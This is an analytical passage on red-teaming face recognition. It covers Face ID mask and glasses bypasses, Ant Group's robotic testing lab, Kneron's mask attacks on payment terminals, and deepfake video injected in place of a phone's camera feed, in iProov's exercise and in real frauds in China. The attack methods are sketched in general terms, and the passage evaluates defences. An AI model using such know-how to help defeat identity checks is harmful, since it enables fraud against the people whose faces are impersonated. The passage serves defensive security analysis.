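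The second video does not show how many masks Bkav discarded or whether the method would work on other faces. The person whose face Bkav copied was present and cooperating. Bkav argued that hidden cameras in a room could collect enough pictures in a few seconds, but it did not demonstrate a mask made that way. As of 2021, the security company Sophos knew of nobody who had successfully repeated the result (*iOS 15 includes Face ID fix for security bypass using 3D models*, 2021).

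Anh said Bkav's masks worked where more realistic ones had failed because Apple had trained the network on real faces and complete masks, so it could recognise something wholly real or wholly fake but not a mixture. This could be true, but Bkav's videos do not prove it. Testing the idea would have required comparing mixed masks with complete masks of equal quality, and Bkav published no such comparison.

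A simpler explanation is that Bkav kept adjusting its mask until the phone accepted it. For example, when the artist's first nose did not work well enough, the staff altered it themselves. Engineers make their training masks before the network is trained, so they cannot shape those masks around the trained network's mistakes. An in-house team could attack each new version as Bkav attacked the finished phone, but it has to stop at some point and release the product, while outsiders can buy the product and keep attacking it for years. The limit of five attempts gives less protection than Norris implied, because attackers can practise on their own phone and need the victim's only at the end.

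### A sleeping owner

Apple's gaze check is meant to stop someone from unlocking a phone by pointing it at its sleeping owner. Three researchers at Xuanwu Lab, a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, bypassed it. Their paper, *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), reported that Face ID took no depth information from the area around the eyes once it had recognised that a person was wearing glasses. They altered an ordinary pair so that the phone mistook the lenses for open, attentive eyes. With the glasses in front of a sleeping volunteer's face, they unlocked the phone and transferred money through a payment app.

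The glasses took less than two minutes to make and did not have to be tailored to the victim. The researchers blamed a trade-off between security and convenience. Apple wanted Face ID to work for people wearing glasses or sunglasses, which can hide the eyes from the camera, so it had to accept less evidence from that part of the face. The researchers recommended also checking the texture and depth of the eyes, which they thought would block the trick without rejecting many genuine users.

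Sophos considered the attack unlikely because the victim would have to remain unaware of the glasses. Chen and colleagues had partly answered this objection by noting that an attacker can hold the glasses without touching the victim's face. The attacker still needs to have the phone and the glasses in the same room as a heavy sleeper, which a partner or flatmate could manage much more easily than a street thief.

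A library of masks would not have caught this flaw either, because the attack used the owner's real, live face without the owner's consent. Apple's engineers had plainly considered sleeping owners, since they built a gaze check to protect them, but testing it with closed and averted eyes would not reveal what happens when the phone switches to a more lenient rule for glasses. They would have had to test the gaze check with each exception Apple had made for convenience.

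### Three repairs

Apple declined to comment on Bkav's demonstrations, but it later disclosed in *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) that a 3D model built to look like the owner "may authenticate via Face ID". Apple said it had fixed the problem by improving its machine learning models, and credited the discovery to Wish Wu of the Light-Year Security Lab at Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company now called Ant Group.

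Apple fixed another flaw with almost the same description in iOS 15 in 2021, and Wu had again found it, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's iOS 15 patches Face ID vulnerability, includes other security upgrades*. NIST's *CVE-2023-41069* records a third fix, in iOS 17 in 2023. SecAlerts (2023) credits Zhice Yang of ShanghaiTech University with finding that flaw.

These notices are better evidence than Bkav's videos, since Apple had no reason to admit to a flaw that did not exist. But they are very short, and Apple did not publish the models' cost, their success rate or the number of attempts they needed. Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether the later models defeated the earlier repairs or exploited something unrelated. Six years after Apple trained Face ID on Hollywood masks, outsiders were still finding artificial faces that it accepted.

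However, the record is bound to favour outsiders, because security notices list flaws in products already in use. A mask that Apple's engineers blocked before release would never appear in one. Nobody outside Apple can compare the number of weaknesses its staff caught with the three they missed.

### Recent evidence and Apple's current advice

*Apple Face ID* (Afonin, 2025), a more reassuring review written in September 2025 for the phone-forensics company Elcomsoft, found no recent, reproducible reports of anyone defeating Face ID outside a laboratory. Afonin also described new research on projecting light patterns to confuse depth sensors, but considered it largely theoretical and did not report a test on Face ID.

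The review's timeline omits all three of Apple's repairs. Afonin also writes that journalists and mask makers later failed to reproduce Bkav's result, but the only such attempt in the timeline is WIRED's, which came out a week before Bkav's first video. The absence of known thefts is still informative, because criminals have had many years to try. It may mean that masks are too much trouble when a thief can watch the victim type the passcode.

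GCVE's *CVE-2025-46286* (2026) describes a more recent Face ID flaw, in which restoring a phone from a backup could prevent it from asking for the passcode immediately after Face ID enrolment. Apple fixed this in iOS 26.2. The flaw did not involve a false face, and finding it required someone to test the order of the steps in the software.

In its current security guide, Apple puts the chance of a random person unlocking the phone at less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* describes the chance of a false match as "higher" for lookalike twins and siblings and for children under 13, where the 2017 guide called it "different". The chance rises further for both groups if the owner has allowed Face ID to work with a mask worn over the nose and mouth against infection. Apple recommends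 a passcode to anyone who is worried about this.

Apple's *Facial matching security* says, in nearly the same words Apple used in 2017, that an additional network defends against photos and masks that imitate a face. It gives no error rate for either.

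## Ant Group: a robotic attack laboratory and a rival's test of payment terminals

Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, uses robotic arms to position masks when it tests face recognition. Its Tianji Lab attacks face and fingerprint recognition in Ant's own products and in other companies' phones. Bkav said that its mask unlocked an iPhone only at very specific angles, which someone holding a mask by hand may miss or be unable to find again.

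### From hand-held tests to robotic arms

Ant divides the laboratory's history into three stages, according to AntTech's *Ant Group’s Biometric Security Testing Lab*, an undated English summary of the company's own account. At first, experts made the attacks by hand, which was too slow to produce meaningful statistics. In 2020, the lab introduced an automated system that runs more than 200,000 test cases on each device without human intervention. In the third stage, the lab added AI-generated attacks and extended its tests to injection attacks and to the links between parts of the system.

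An Alipay patent, first filed in China in July 2020, explains why the company wanted robots. Zheng and Chang (2022), in *Biometric recognition attack test methods, apparatuses, and devices*, write that machine learning gives somewhat random results, so testers need many attempts. Human testers are slow, vary in how they hold things and struggle to repeat what they did.

In the patented method, a tester enters the details of an enrolled person. Software searches a library for test objects, such as photos or masks, that resemble the enrolled face closely enough. A robotic arm with its own camera picks one up and holds it in front of the device. The arm moves the object through a series of distances and angles, and the software records whether the device accepts it at each one. The arm can also change an image's brightness, colour saturation or playback speed.

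AntTech's account of the laboratory is similar to the design in the patent, which does not by itself prove that anyone uses it. The arms present photos, videos, masks and head models. The lighting ranges from 50 lux, about as dim as a living room in the evening, to 100,000 lux, about as bright as direct sunlight, and its colour ranges from that of warm bulbs to daylight. The system measures and corrects the lighting automatically. A mobile robot moves between test stations, so testing can continue day and night.

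This range of lighting is probably more useful than the patent's approach of adjusting temperature, humidity and light to a fixed reference, because a thief will choose whatever light helps the attack. Zheng and Chang suggest choosing conditions that interfere as little as possible with the recognition component. A fixed reference makes it fair to compare two phones, which is also the aim of a companion patent, mainly about fingerprints, by Zheng, Zhu and Zhang (2022), *Methods, apparatuses, devices, and systems for testing biometric recognition device*.

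### What the robots add

The most obvious gain is endurance. If each case took ten seconds, one arm running nonstop would finish 200,000 cases in about 23 days. A person working eight hours a day, five days a week, would need about 14 weeks.

Repeatability may matter more to the blue team. If a mask gets past liveness detection once, a robot can return it to the same position 100 times to test whether the success was a fluke, then change only the light. A human tester who changes the light will also move the mask a little, so the engineers cannot be sure which change affected the result.

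Robots also make regression testing more realistic, because they can present the actual masks and screens, instead of recordings, to each new version. The patent's library helps by labelling each object with a code that the arm can look up. Masks wear out, so if an old one stops working after an update, the laboratory should also try it on the previous version.

### Why 200,000 cases are not 200,000 attacks

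In Zheng and Chang's example, an arm presents one photo in 27 positions and the device accepts it in two, which they calculate as an attack success rate of 2/27, or 7.4%. This is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. If the same two positions always work, an attacker who has practised on an identical phone can use one of them and succeed every time.

The percentage also depends on which positions the testers include. Adding another 27 at angles too steep for the attack to work would halve the success rate to 3.7% without making the phone safer. The blue team would learn more from a map of the positions that worked and how often each one worked when the robot repeated it.

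The 27 results are also related, because they all come from the same picture of the same face. If the device recognises the photo as a fake in one position, it will probably do so in the next. Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating how many independent results a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number of cases per object, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same object. *ρ* is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

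Ant has not published a breakdown of its 200,000 cases or said how many involve faces rather than fingerprints. They might, for example, consist of 200 photos, masks and models, each presented in 1,000 combinations of position and light. If results for the same item had a correlation of 0.3, the 200,000 cases would be equivalent to about 665 independent results, and if the correlation were 1, to only 200. A company that calculated a confidence limit as if all 200,000 were independent would therefore greatly overstate its certainty.

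Even 665 independent results would only be informative about objects similar to those in the library, and people still have to think of new ones. The laboratory tried more than 300 formulations of fake fingerprint material and selected about 20 that worked. The number of materials is a better indication of the tests' breadth than the number of times a robot pressed them against a sensor. Ant gives no comparable figure for masks.

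Good masks take a long time to make. Qingfei Technologies, a Beijing company that tests face recognition for phone makers and payment companies, needs up to 40 working days to make its most elaborate models, according to KrASIA's *Companies are hacking facial recognition to make it safer*, a reprint of a 2020 newspaper article. A robot makes it easy to present a mask thousands of times, but the laboratory still has to make or buy the mask.

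AntTech describes a system that can automatically select attack materials and identify a device's weak points. This could find a bad angle that no engineer would have tried, but the search is limited to the objects and movements its designers gave it. An arm holding a rigid head model cannot reproduce WIRED's attempt on Face ID, which used a mask with a living person's eyes behind it. The search would also miss attacks such as putting altered glasses on a sleeping phone owner.

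Presenting objects to a camera also doesn't test for injection attacks. Zhang (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a presentation on secure cameras, warns about deepfakes injected as a live image stream. Google's requirements for Android phones, described in *Measure biometric unlock security*, assess the two problems separately. A phone's "architectural security" depends partly on whether someone who has compromised its operating system can inject synthetic data, while a separate rate measures how often the phone accepts fakes. Ant says its newer tests also cover injection, but testing for it requires software, as does finding the flaws that university researchers have reported in the payment apps around the face check.

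### ZOLOZ and generated faces

Ant's identity-verification brand, ZOLOZ, launched an anti-deepfake product, ZOLOZ Deeper, in April 2024. Li (2024), in *蚂蚁数科发布反深伪产品 拦截“AI换脸”风险*, reports that Tianji Lab generated more than 300,000 samples for it with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to make forgeries and another learns to detect them. The laboratory also runs more than 20,000 attack-and-defence tests on the product every month, simulating over a hundred kinds of forgery.

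If the lab divided its tests equally among a hundred kinds of attack, each kind would get about 200 tests a month, enough to notice when an update has badly weakened the product against it. But ZOLOZ did not publish success rates for any kind or say how many kinds were new each month.

The same laboratory supplies the training samples and runs the monthly tests. The product could therefore overfit to the laboratory's generator unless the tests also use generators kept out of training. Li does not say whether they do, and calls the 300,000 images "test samples" while explaining that ZOLOZ trains on them.

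ZOLOZ also said that no deepfakes got through in the product's first month at a large Indonesian bank. But a bank only learns about a missed deepfake when something exposes it, such as an unpaid loan or a complaint from the real owner of the identity, and this can easily take more than a month. ZOLOZ did not say how many attacks the product stopped in that time, so the claim is hard to interpret even if it is true.

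More than 70% of new enrolments in some markets may be deepfake attempts, according to Ant International, the group's overseas business, in Fortune's *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (2025). An attack rate that high would change the trade-off between security and convenience. In the invented bank example, attacks were rare, so the repair that cut accepted replays from 12% to 9% on an unfamiliar screen turned away 500 genuine users for each extra attack it stopped. If 70,000 of every 100,000 enrolments were attacks, the same repair would stop 2,100 more attacks and turn away only 450 more genuine users.

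ZOLOZ has also invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. Li says it set up a reward pool of "over a million" but does not name the currency. The currency is probably yuan, since Li specifies dollars when discussing American rewards, so the pool would be worth at least about $140,000. Biometric Update's *Zoloz enters the war on deepfakes with biometric detection software* calls it a "multi-million dollar" pool, which looks like a mistake. Pandaily's *Ant Group’s Tech Brand Launched “ZOLOZ Deeper” to Combat Deepfake Threats* reports that Tao Ye, the product's director, said that security is never absolute and that ZOLOZ wanted help from outside experts.

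### Kneron's tests

Outsiders had tested Alipay without an invitation some years earlier. *Alipay responds to risks of facial recognition payment* (Zhu, 2019) reports that in September 2019, Alipay responded to public worries about a face-swapping app by saying that no photo, however realistic, could trick its face payments. Three months later, the AI company Kneron reported that it had used masks to fool the payment terminals of Alipay and its rival WeChat. This did not directly contradict Alipay's statement, which was about photos.

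Roberts (2019) writes in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* that Kneron's staff made purchases in Asian shops using high-quality 3D masks. The staff also reported getting past a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with a photo on a phone screen. If accurate, the Schiphol result is more worrying technically, because almost anyone can show a photo on a phone. The masks came from specialist makers in Japan, and Kneron acknowledged that fraud with such masks was unlikely to become widespread, though it might be worthwhile against someone rich or famous.

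Kneron showed journalists a video of the payment tests but asked them not to publish it. HSToday's *Researchers Fooled Chinese Facial Recognition Terminals with a Mask*, quoting The Verge, describes a tester who wore a mask of his own face. The terminals accepted the mask as a live face, so liveness detection had failed. But because the mask was modelled on the tester's own head, it presumably fitted well, and any visible part of his face was a perfect match. A thief wearing the same mask might not have done so well. Any checks for unusual spending on Alipay's servers would also probably not have flagged a customer using his own account.

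Inquirer's *Facial recognition tech fooled by masks and photos* reports that only one person carried out the tests in the video and that Kneron did not make clear whether every attempt had succeeded. The press accounts also disagree about what Kneron tested at Schiphol. Retail Customer Experience's *Researchers* (2019), citing Business Insider, describes a printed mask at a passport control gate instead of a phone at a boarding terminal. Kneron may have tested both, or a journalist may have confused them. A detailed report from Kneron would have resolved the discrepancy.

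Kneron had a commercial reason to make other systems look weak, because it was developing face recognition that runs entirely on the user's device. Its chief executive, Albert Liu, accused other firms of "taking shortcuts at the expense of security" and said the technology to fix the problems already existed. But Kneron also admitted that it failed to fool some systems, including the iPhone X, which makes its account somewhat more believable.

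Alipay, WeChat and Schiphol did not respond to Roberts before publication. On 18 December, Alipay said that it had asked Kneron for details, but that Kneron had removed its video without providing them, according to EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay*. WeChat said it had several defences against photos, videos and masks. Both promised full compensation to customers who lost money through unauthorised face payments. In their replies, neither company said whether it had tried to reproduce the attack with its own mask to check Kneron's claim.

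Kneron's result does not show that Ant's robots failed, because Kneron ran its test before 2020, the year Ant gives for the automated system. The robots might have caught the problem, or they might have missed it because a mask on a stand has no living eyes. Kneron's method had the advantage of testing terminals as shops had installed them, up to a completed purchase, which adding more robots would not do.

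### When the laboratory tests other companies' phones

Tianji Lab has tested 70% of the new Android devices released over three years, according to AntTech's *IEEE Publishes Three International Standards for Biometric Recognition Performance Evaluation*. It is an outside tester for those phones but an in-house laboratory for ZOLOZ, and its work for other companies does not make its tests of Ant's own products any more independent.

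Being an outsider also doesn't by itself make its phone tests independent audits. If the phone makers pay for the tests and control the reports, the tests are commissioned. There seems to be no public list of phones that failed.

Ant has good reason to be strict. Alipay has promised to compensate victims of face-payment fraud, so a phone with weak face recognition could cost Ant money, whereas an ordinary testing company mainly risks its reputation. But Ant also wants Alipay to work on as many phones as possible, which is a reason to be lenient. Because ZOLOZ sells face verification, a maker of competing software might hesitate to show Ant's staff where that software is weak.

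Ant also led the work on an international standard for evaluating face recognition, published in 2023, and in 2015 it co-founded the IIFAA, an industry alliance that sets authentication requirements for phones. According to Zhang, the alliance covers 43 phone brands and more than 900 models. Chang (2020), in *Digital ID usage*, calls its authentication methods "neutral", but the slides carry Ant's copyright notice, and Chang appears to be the same Wenting Chang who co-invented the robotic attack test. These ties don't show that the tests are bad, but if Ant's experts overlook an attack, it may be missing from the standard, the alliance's requirements and the laboratory's tests, and the makers of most new Android phones may overlook it too.

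China's national accreditation service has accredited the laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Accreditation is valuable because a company's own tests can be very poor. "Anyone can do it, but it can be done very badly," Sébastien Marcel, a biometrics researcher at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, said in a newspaper article that KrASIA reprinted. Even with accreditation, Ant still has a stake in the results for its own products.

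Phone makers can reduce their dependence on Ant by using more than one laboratory. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also runs accredited automated tests for faces and fingerprints, according to its *The biometric security detection of CTTL helps smart terminal companies*. Like Ant, it co-founded the IIFAA, so the two may share some assumptions. TrinamiX, a German company whose face authentication works from behind a phone's screen, obtained certificates under Android's and the FIDO Alliance's schemes a month before getting one from the IIFAA, according to Biometric Update's *TrinamiX facial authentication from behind OLED now certified by IIFAA*.

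Buyers of ZOLOZ should ask for similar outside evidence. Ant Digital Technologies, the Ant business that sells the product, advertises "red-team style testing" on its security page but says the page does not claim third-party certification.

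## iProov's in-house red team: false video in place of the camera

iProov, a London company that sells face verification, has a red team that got past a mobile identity check without showing anything to the phone's camera. The team replaced the camera's output with video in which software had swapped in another person's face, and the app accepted it. On 17 December 2025, iProov (2025) announced that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE had published the exercise in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

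### The exercise

The team, led by Panos Papadopoulos, targeted the kind of check that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use when a new customer applies on a phone. They collected personal details and high-resolution photographs from the internet. When the app asked for live video, software put the face from the photographs onto a video in real time, and the phone passed the result to the app as if its own camera had recorded it.

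Matching was probably the easier check to fool, since face-swapping software is designed to reproduce a particular face. There may also have been few signs of fakery for liveness detection to pick up, because a live face swap keeps the movements of the real person underneath. According to iProov, the method works on an ordinary Android phone with its built-in restrictions in place.

iProov did not publish the number of attempts, so the exercise shows that the attack can work but not how often. The accounts of it also differ. iProov says Papadopoulos authenticated under a "fictitious identity", but the steps listed by PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's catalogue, have the team passing as a real victim. Impersonating a real person is harder if the app compares the video with a genuine passport photo. For an invented person, the attacker can make the document and the face to match.

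Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes a "test environment" and a simulated application, but iProov mentions neither. If Mitchell is right, the team may not have faced the bank's other defences, such as a rule against many applications from one phone.

### Whose liveness detection failed

iProov identifies the target only as "a financial services application". MITRE's entry calls it a mobile facial authentication service. Neither names the app or the company that supplied its liveness detection.

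The target was probably not iProov's own product, because iProov used the result to argue that active liveness detection, which asks the user to move, is "particularly vulnerable". iProov's best-known product instead flashes colours from the phone's screen and examines how the face reflects them. If the target belonged to another company, this was an outsider's test by a firm with a commercial interest in the result, much like Kneron's test of payment terminals.

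iProov does not report trying the same attack on its own product. MITRE's entry describes the attack as able to evade both active and passive liveness detection, which gives less support to iProov's sales argument. Coloured light may not remain an effective defence. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told China National Radio for *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (2026) that AI-generated video can now imitate coloured reflections as well as nods and open mouths. Zhang did not mention iProov or describe a test of its product.

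iProov calls MITRE's publication "independent, third-party validation". This seems too strong. MITRE accepts contributions from many companies, and its entry credits the exercise to iProov's red team without any sign that MITRE repeated it. PromptRiskDB also dates the exercise to 2024, so the app may have changed by the time of the announcement.

iProov does not say whether it warned the app's owner. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, did so after a similar experiment. Moore used a doctored identity document and injected video to open a bank account, then immediately closed it and told the bank, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026). ESET is better known for antivirus software than for face verification, so his result is useful support for iProov's general claim.

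### Why masks and screens do not reveal the problem

A red team that only holds objects up to a camera does not test for this attack. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* notes that the false video replaces the camera's output before liveness detection begins. The video therefore has none of the reflections or moiré of a filmed screen.

Showing the camera a deepfake on a screen is a poor substitute for an injection test. Liveness detection may reject it because of the screen, even if it can't recognise the deepfake. The team would then record a success, although an attacker who injected the same file would get in.

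Injection also allows far more attempts. In slides for eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases, iProov (2023) pointed out that attackers make presentation attacks one at a time but can automate injection. For example, a fraudster who made 20 attempts a month with a good mask and succeeded in 30% of them would open six accounts, while one who injected video 10,000 times and succeeded in 2% would open 200. A red team that ranked its findings by success rate alone would fix the mask problem first.

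### How many tools can do it

Only some face-swapping tools are suitable for attacking a live check. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) examined 17 that its researchers found on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a live check.

The researchers did not test the tools, so these counts rely on the tools' documentation and websites. Sellers may exaggerate what their software can do, but most of the tools were intended for entertainment or creative work, and their makers had little reason to advertise features useful for fraud. The number of suitable tools is also a poor guide to the number of attacks, since many fraudsters can use the same tool.

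The Forum separately assessed eight tools for replacing a camera's output. Only three could carry a live stream, and most had trouble keeping up with a check's instructions. The Forum concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably. However, it collected its sample by April 2025, and the tools have kept changing. In August 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) described another toolkit that passes off fake photos and video as a live camera feed.

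### Checking the phone and its camera

A device integrity check looks for signs of tampering with the phone or the app. It may test whether the owner has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, or look for a virtual camera, which exists only in software. Four of the Forum's eight injection tools needed those restrictions removed, and the other four were said not to. A test for removed restrictions could therefore miss half the tools, and would have missed iProov's attack.

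Three of the eight tools installed a virtual camera that looked like a genuine device to every app. *Virtual camera detection* describes a test for such cameras, which requests unusual picture sizes and frame rates and times the response. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware. In one pair of sessions, four of six changes took the real camera more than 50 times as long as the virtual one. The paper's researchers, who work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, trained a model on such differences using data from about 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

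The results show that this check is hard to rely on alone. The model rejected 14.6% of genuine users when Verigram set it to let through 10% of attacks, and 68.3% when set to let through only 1%. Verigram suggests using a lenient setting and leaving later checks to catch the rest, which is sensible if those checks do not miss the same attacks. The model also cannot detect an attacker who leaves the real camera in place and overwrites its video afterwards.

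Verigram's method works in a web browser. The Forum found that injection tools sometimes got past checks in browsers but generally failed against software built into an app, which can test its own integrity. A company that offers both should have its red team attack the browser version first, since a fraudster can choose the weaker one. Even in an app, these checks depend on information from a phone that the attacker controls, and university researchers have found ways to tamper with an app's messages.

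### Signing the video at the camera

Signed capture applies the protection closer to the lens. A secure chip digitally signs the video with a secret key that ordinary apps cannot read, and the company's server rejects video without a valid signature. The server can also send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so an attacker cannot reuse an old recording. Face ID also signs its camera data.

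If an attacker can replace the video before it reaches the chip, the chip will sign the false video. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a deepfake playing on a screen, because it proves only that the camera recorded a scene. That would be a presentation attack, though, and the video would contain the traces that a screen leaves.

The variety of phones that a bank's customers own is a bigger difficulty. Zhang Xiaohan told China National Radio that some cheaper phones, and phones with their restrictions removed, cannot guarantee that video arrives unaltered. A bank that insists on signed video would have to turn away some customers with these phones. If it makes an exception, attackers will use the same phones. Moore nevertheless considers device signals and cryptography the strongest evidence available, according to Biometric Update.

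### Asking for something unexpected

An unpredictable challenge asks the user to do something an attacker could not have filmed in advance, such as turning left while covering the mouth. This stops most prepared video but not a live face swap, which copies the attacker's own movements. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, therefore recommends checking the source of the video and combining random challenges with strict time limits.

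Challenges can still help if they make the face swap go wrong. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers. A third were genuine, and the rest used one of two face-swapping tools to inject video. The researchers ran an existing deepfake detector, not trained on either tool, while the volunteers held still and then while they performed a random series of gestures.

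The study measured the detector's AUC, which is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen attack more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when averaged over all the gestures. The results for each kind of gesture were less consistent:

| What the volunteer did | AUC against tool A | AUC against tool B |
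|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest is the drop against tool B, from 0.910 to 0.840, when people covered part of the face. Tool B had a setting that leaves a hand in front of the face unaltered. This may explain the drop, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the setting off. If it does, a gesture that exposed older face swaps can make newer ones harder to detect, so a red team should retest its list of challenges whenever the tools change.

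The swaps also caused a delay. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy each request, against 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks. But each session's average delay alone gave an AUC of only 0.732, which means that when a genuine session was compared with an attack, the genuine user was slower about 27% of the time. A time limit short enough to stop most attackers would exclude many genuine users, especially those who move slowly. A faster computer might also shorten the attacker's delay.

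The complete system accepted two of 72 attacks but rejected four of 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%. Firc and colleagues left out sessions that timed out, so the share of genuine users who fail in practice could be higher.

These findings support only part of iProov's case against active liveness detection. Checking only that someone moved does almost nothing to stop a live face swap, but asking people to move can still help if the company also examines how the face looks while it moves.

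### Examining the video on a server

A company can also analyse the video on its own server, where the attacker cannot alter the software. It may look for flicker, visible seams or lighting that does not match the room. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and Miyagawa, 2025) describes a method that instead uses feature vectors from a face recognition network to check whether the person's apparent identity drifts during the video and how far it differs from the registered photo.

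The comparison depends on the registered photo being genuine, which is a reasonable assumption when an existing customer logs in. But an attacker who opens an account with a doctored document, as Moore did, may have supplied both the photo and the video and can make them match. The drift over time would then be the only useful part of the method.

Poor video quality could make face swaps either easier or harder to detect. The World Economic Forum advises companies to examine the compressed video that reaches the server because compression often makes a swap's flaws more obvious. Amada and colleagues, however, treat poor image quality as an obstacle to detection. A red team should therefore send its attacks at the quality that customers' phones normally produce.

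Server analysis can also take a lot of resources. Zhang Xiaohan pointed out that a company may be unable to run its most elaborate checks on every request, while an attacker needs few resources for each attempt. The company could reserve those checks for suspicious sessions, such as a login from a new phone. But an attacker would then only have to avoid looking suspicious, so the red team also needs to test the rule that selects the sessions.

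### Two crimes in China

Criminals had injected false video years before iProov's exercise. In January 2021, Shanghai authorities announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for a fraud involving fake tax invoices. The pair bought photos and personal information on the black market and animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. According to PromptRiskDB, they used a virtual camera to feed the animated video into the tax system's face check. They then issued invoices through a shell company.

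The fraud began in 2018 and brought in $77 million, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Biometric Update puts the total at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. These figures may be the face value of the invoices, in which case the pair probably kept much less.

A court in Hangzhou published a similar case in 2026. It drew wide attention that October, when it appeared in Baotou Daily's *2人用AI生成视频逃过平台人脸核验* (2026) and elsewhere. Two people obtained strangers' photos, phone numbers and identity details through a foreign social network. They made videos of the faces nodding and blinking, substituted these for the phone's camera feed and logged in to accounts on a shopping platform. They sold the victims' delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents, and charged people for false identity verification.

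They got into nearly 30 accounts, according to *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The court ordered a public apology and 5,857 yuan in damages, less than $1,000. The commentary criticised platforms that rely on a few cheap movement checks or respond slowly to injection attacks.

These cases are better evidence that injection works against systems in use than iProov's announcement is, because neither the court nor the prosecutors were selling a rival product. The success rate is unknown because nobody reported how many attempts failed. In both cases, the criminals seem to have prepared videos of the movements they expected the check to request. An unpredictable challenge might have stopped them, but it probably wouldn't have stopped iProov's team, which swapped faces live.

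### Using real fraud to plan the next attack

A confirmed fraud gives a red team a method that has worked on a real system. AVID credits its record of the tax fraud to Ant Group's AISEC team, so at least one company's security staff had studied that crime by 2023.

To learn from a case, the company has to keep the video its server received, details of the phone and camera, the timing of each response and the scores from each check. Engineers can then work out which checks failed. The red team should recreate the attack with colleagues who have agreed to take part, since the original recording shows a victim's face. It should also search earlier sessions for the same pattern, because the fraudster may have opened other accounts.

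In *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (Cui, 2026), Wei Jiaqi, an expert at the Chinese company Tianyi Security Technology, says companies should quickly turn real cases into test scenarios and also test against new generators, unknown methods and combinations of attacks. After the Hangzhou case, for example, a platform might ask users for random movements instead of a fixed sequence of nods and blinks. Its red team should then try a live face swap, since criminals are likely to do the same once their prepared videos stop working.

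The shopping platform or bank that has evidence of fraud often isn't the company that needs it, because a supplier may own the face model and employ the red team. People's Daily Online warns that the two companies may blame each other when something goes wrong. The World Economic Forum recommends that fraud staff regularly send confirmed cases to the supplier, with standard labels such as "suspected face swap" so that both companies count cases the same way. It also recommends regular red-team exercises against new face-swapping tools. A bank would benefit from a contract that covers the exchange of evidence, including how soon the supplier must test a reported attack.

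Confirmed fraud cases are also a biased guide, because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. A team that plans entirely from them may keep improving its defences against clumsy criminals. One remedy is to examine a random sample of sessions that the system accepted and nobody questioned. If one in 200 accepted sessions were fake, a sample of 1,000 would contain five on average, with only a 0.7% chance of containing none.

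A good face swap may fool the reviewers too, so the company should follow the sampled accounts for several months. An unpaid loan, a complaint or a phone shared by several accounts could reveal a fraud. If every reviewer had accepted the video used to open such an account, the red team should try to reproduce that video next.

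## Universities: flaws in the apps around the face model

Two university teams got past the face checks in phone apps by exploiting mistakes in how the phone and the company's server share the work. They didn't need a better mask or deepfake. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), tested finished apps, including WeChat and Alipay. *The Living Dead*, a 2023 conference talk by Wang, Luo and Lau from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examined software development kits, the ready-made code that app developers get from face recognition companies and build into their apps.

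The two teams worked independently and found similar mistakes, which makes both studies more convincing. But the products have changed since, so the figures describe them as they were in the early 2020s.

### Why the server cannot trust the phone

In these apps, the phone records the face, usually runs a first liveness check, and then sends pictures to a server, which does the matching and may check liveness again. An attacker needs the victim's phone to unlock an iPhone with Face ID, but in a remote check they can use their own phone and alter its software. The server therefore cannot rely on anything the phone sends.

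The safest design would send the whole video to the server and run the liveness check there. Wang and colleagues give three reasons why many developers avoid this. A video has roughly 100 times as many frames as the one to three pictures that other designs send, which is a problem on a poor mobile connection. A phone can detect a missed nod immediately and ask for only that movement again, whereas a server that rejects a finished video makes the user start over. Running the models on a server is also expensive. Most mobile apps therefore split liveness detection between the phone and the server.

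### How the Fudan team chose and tested apps

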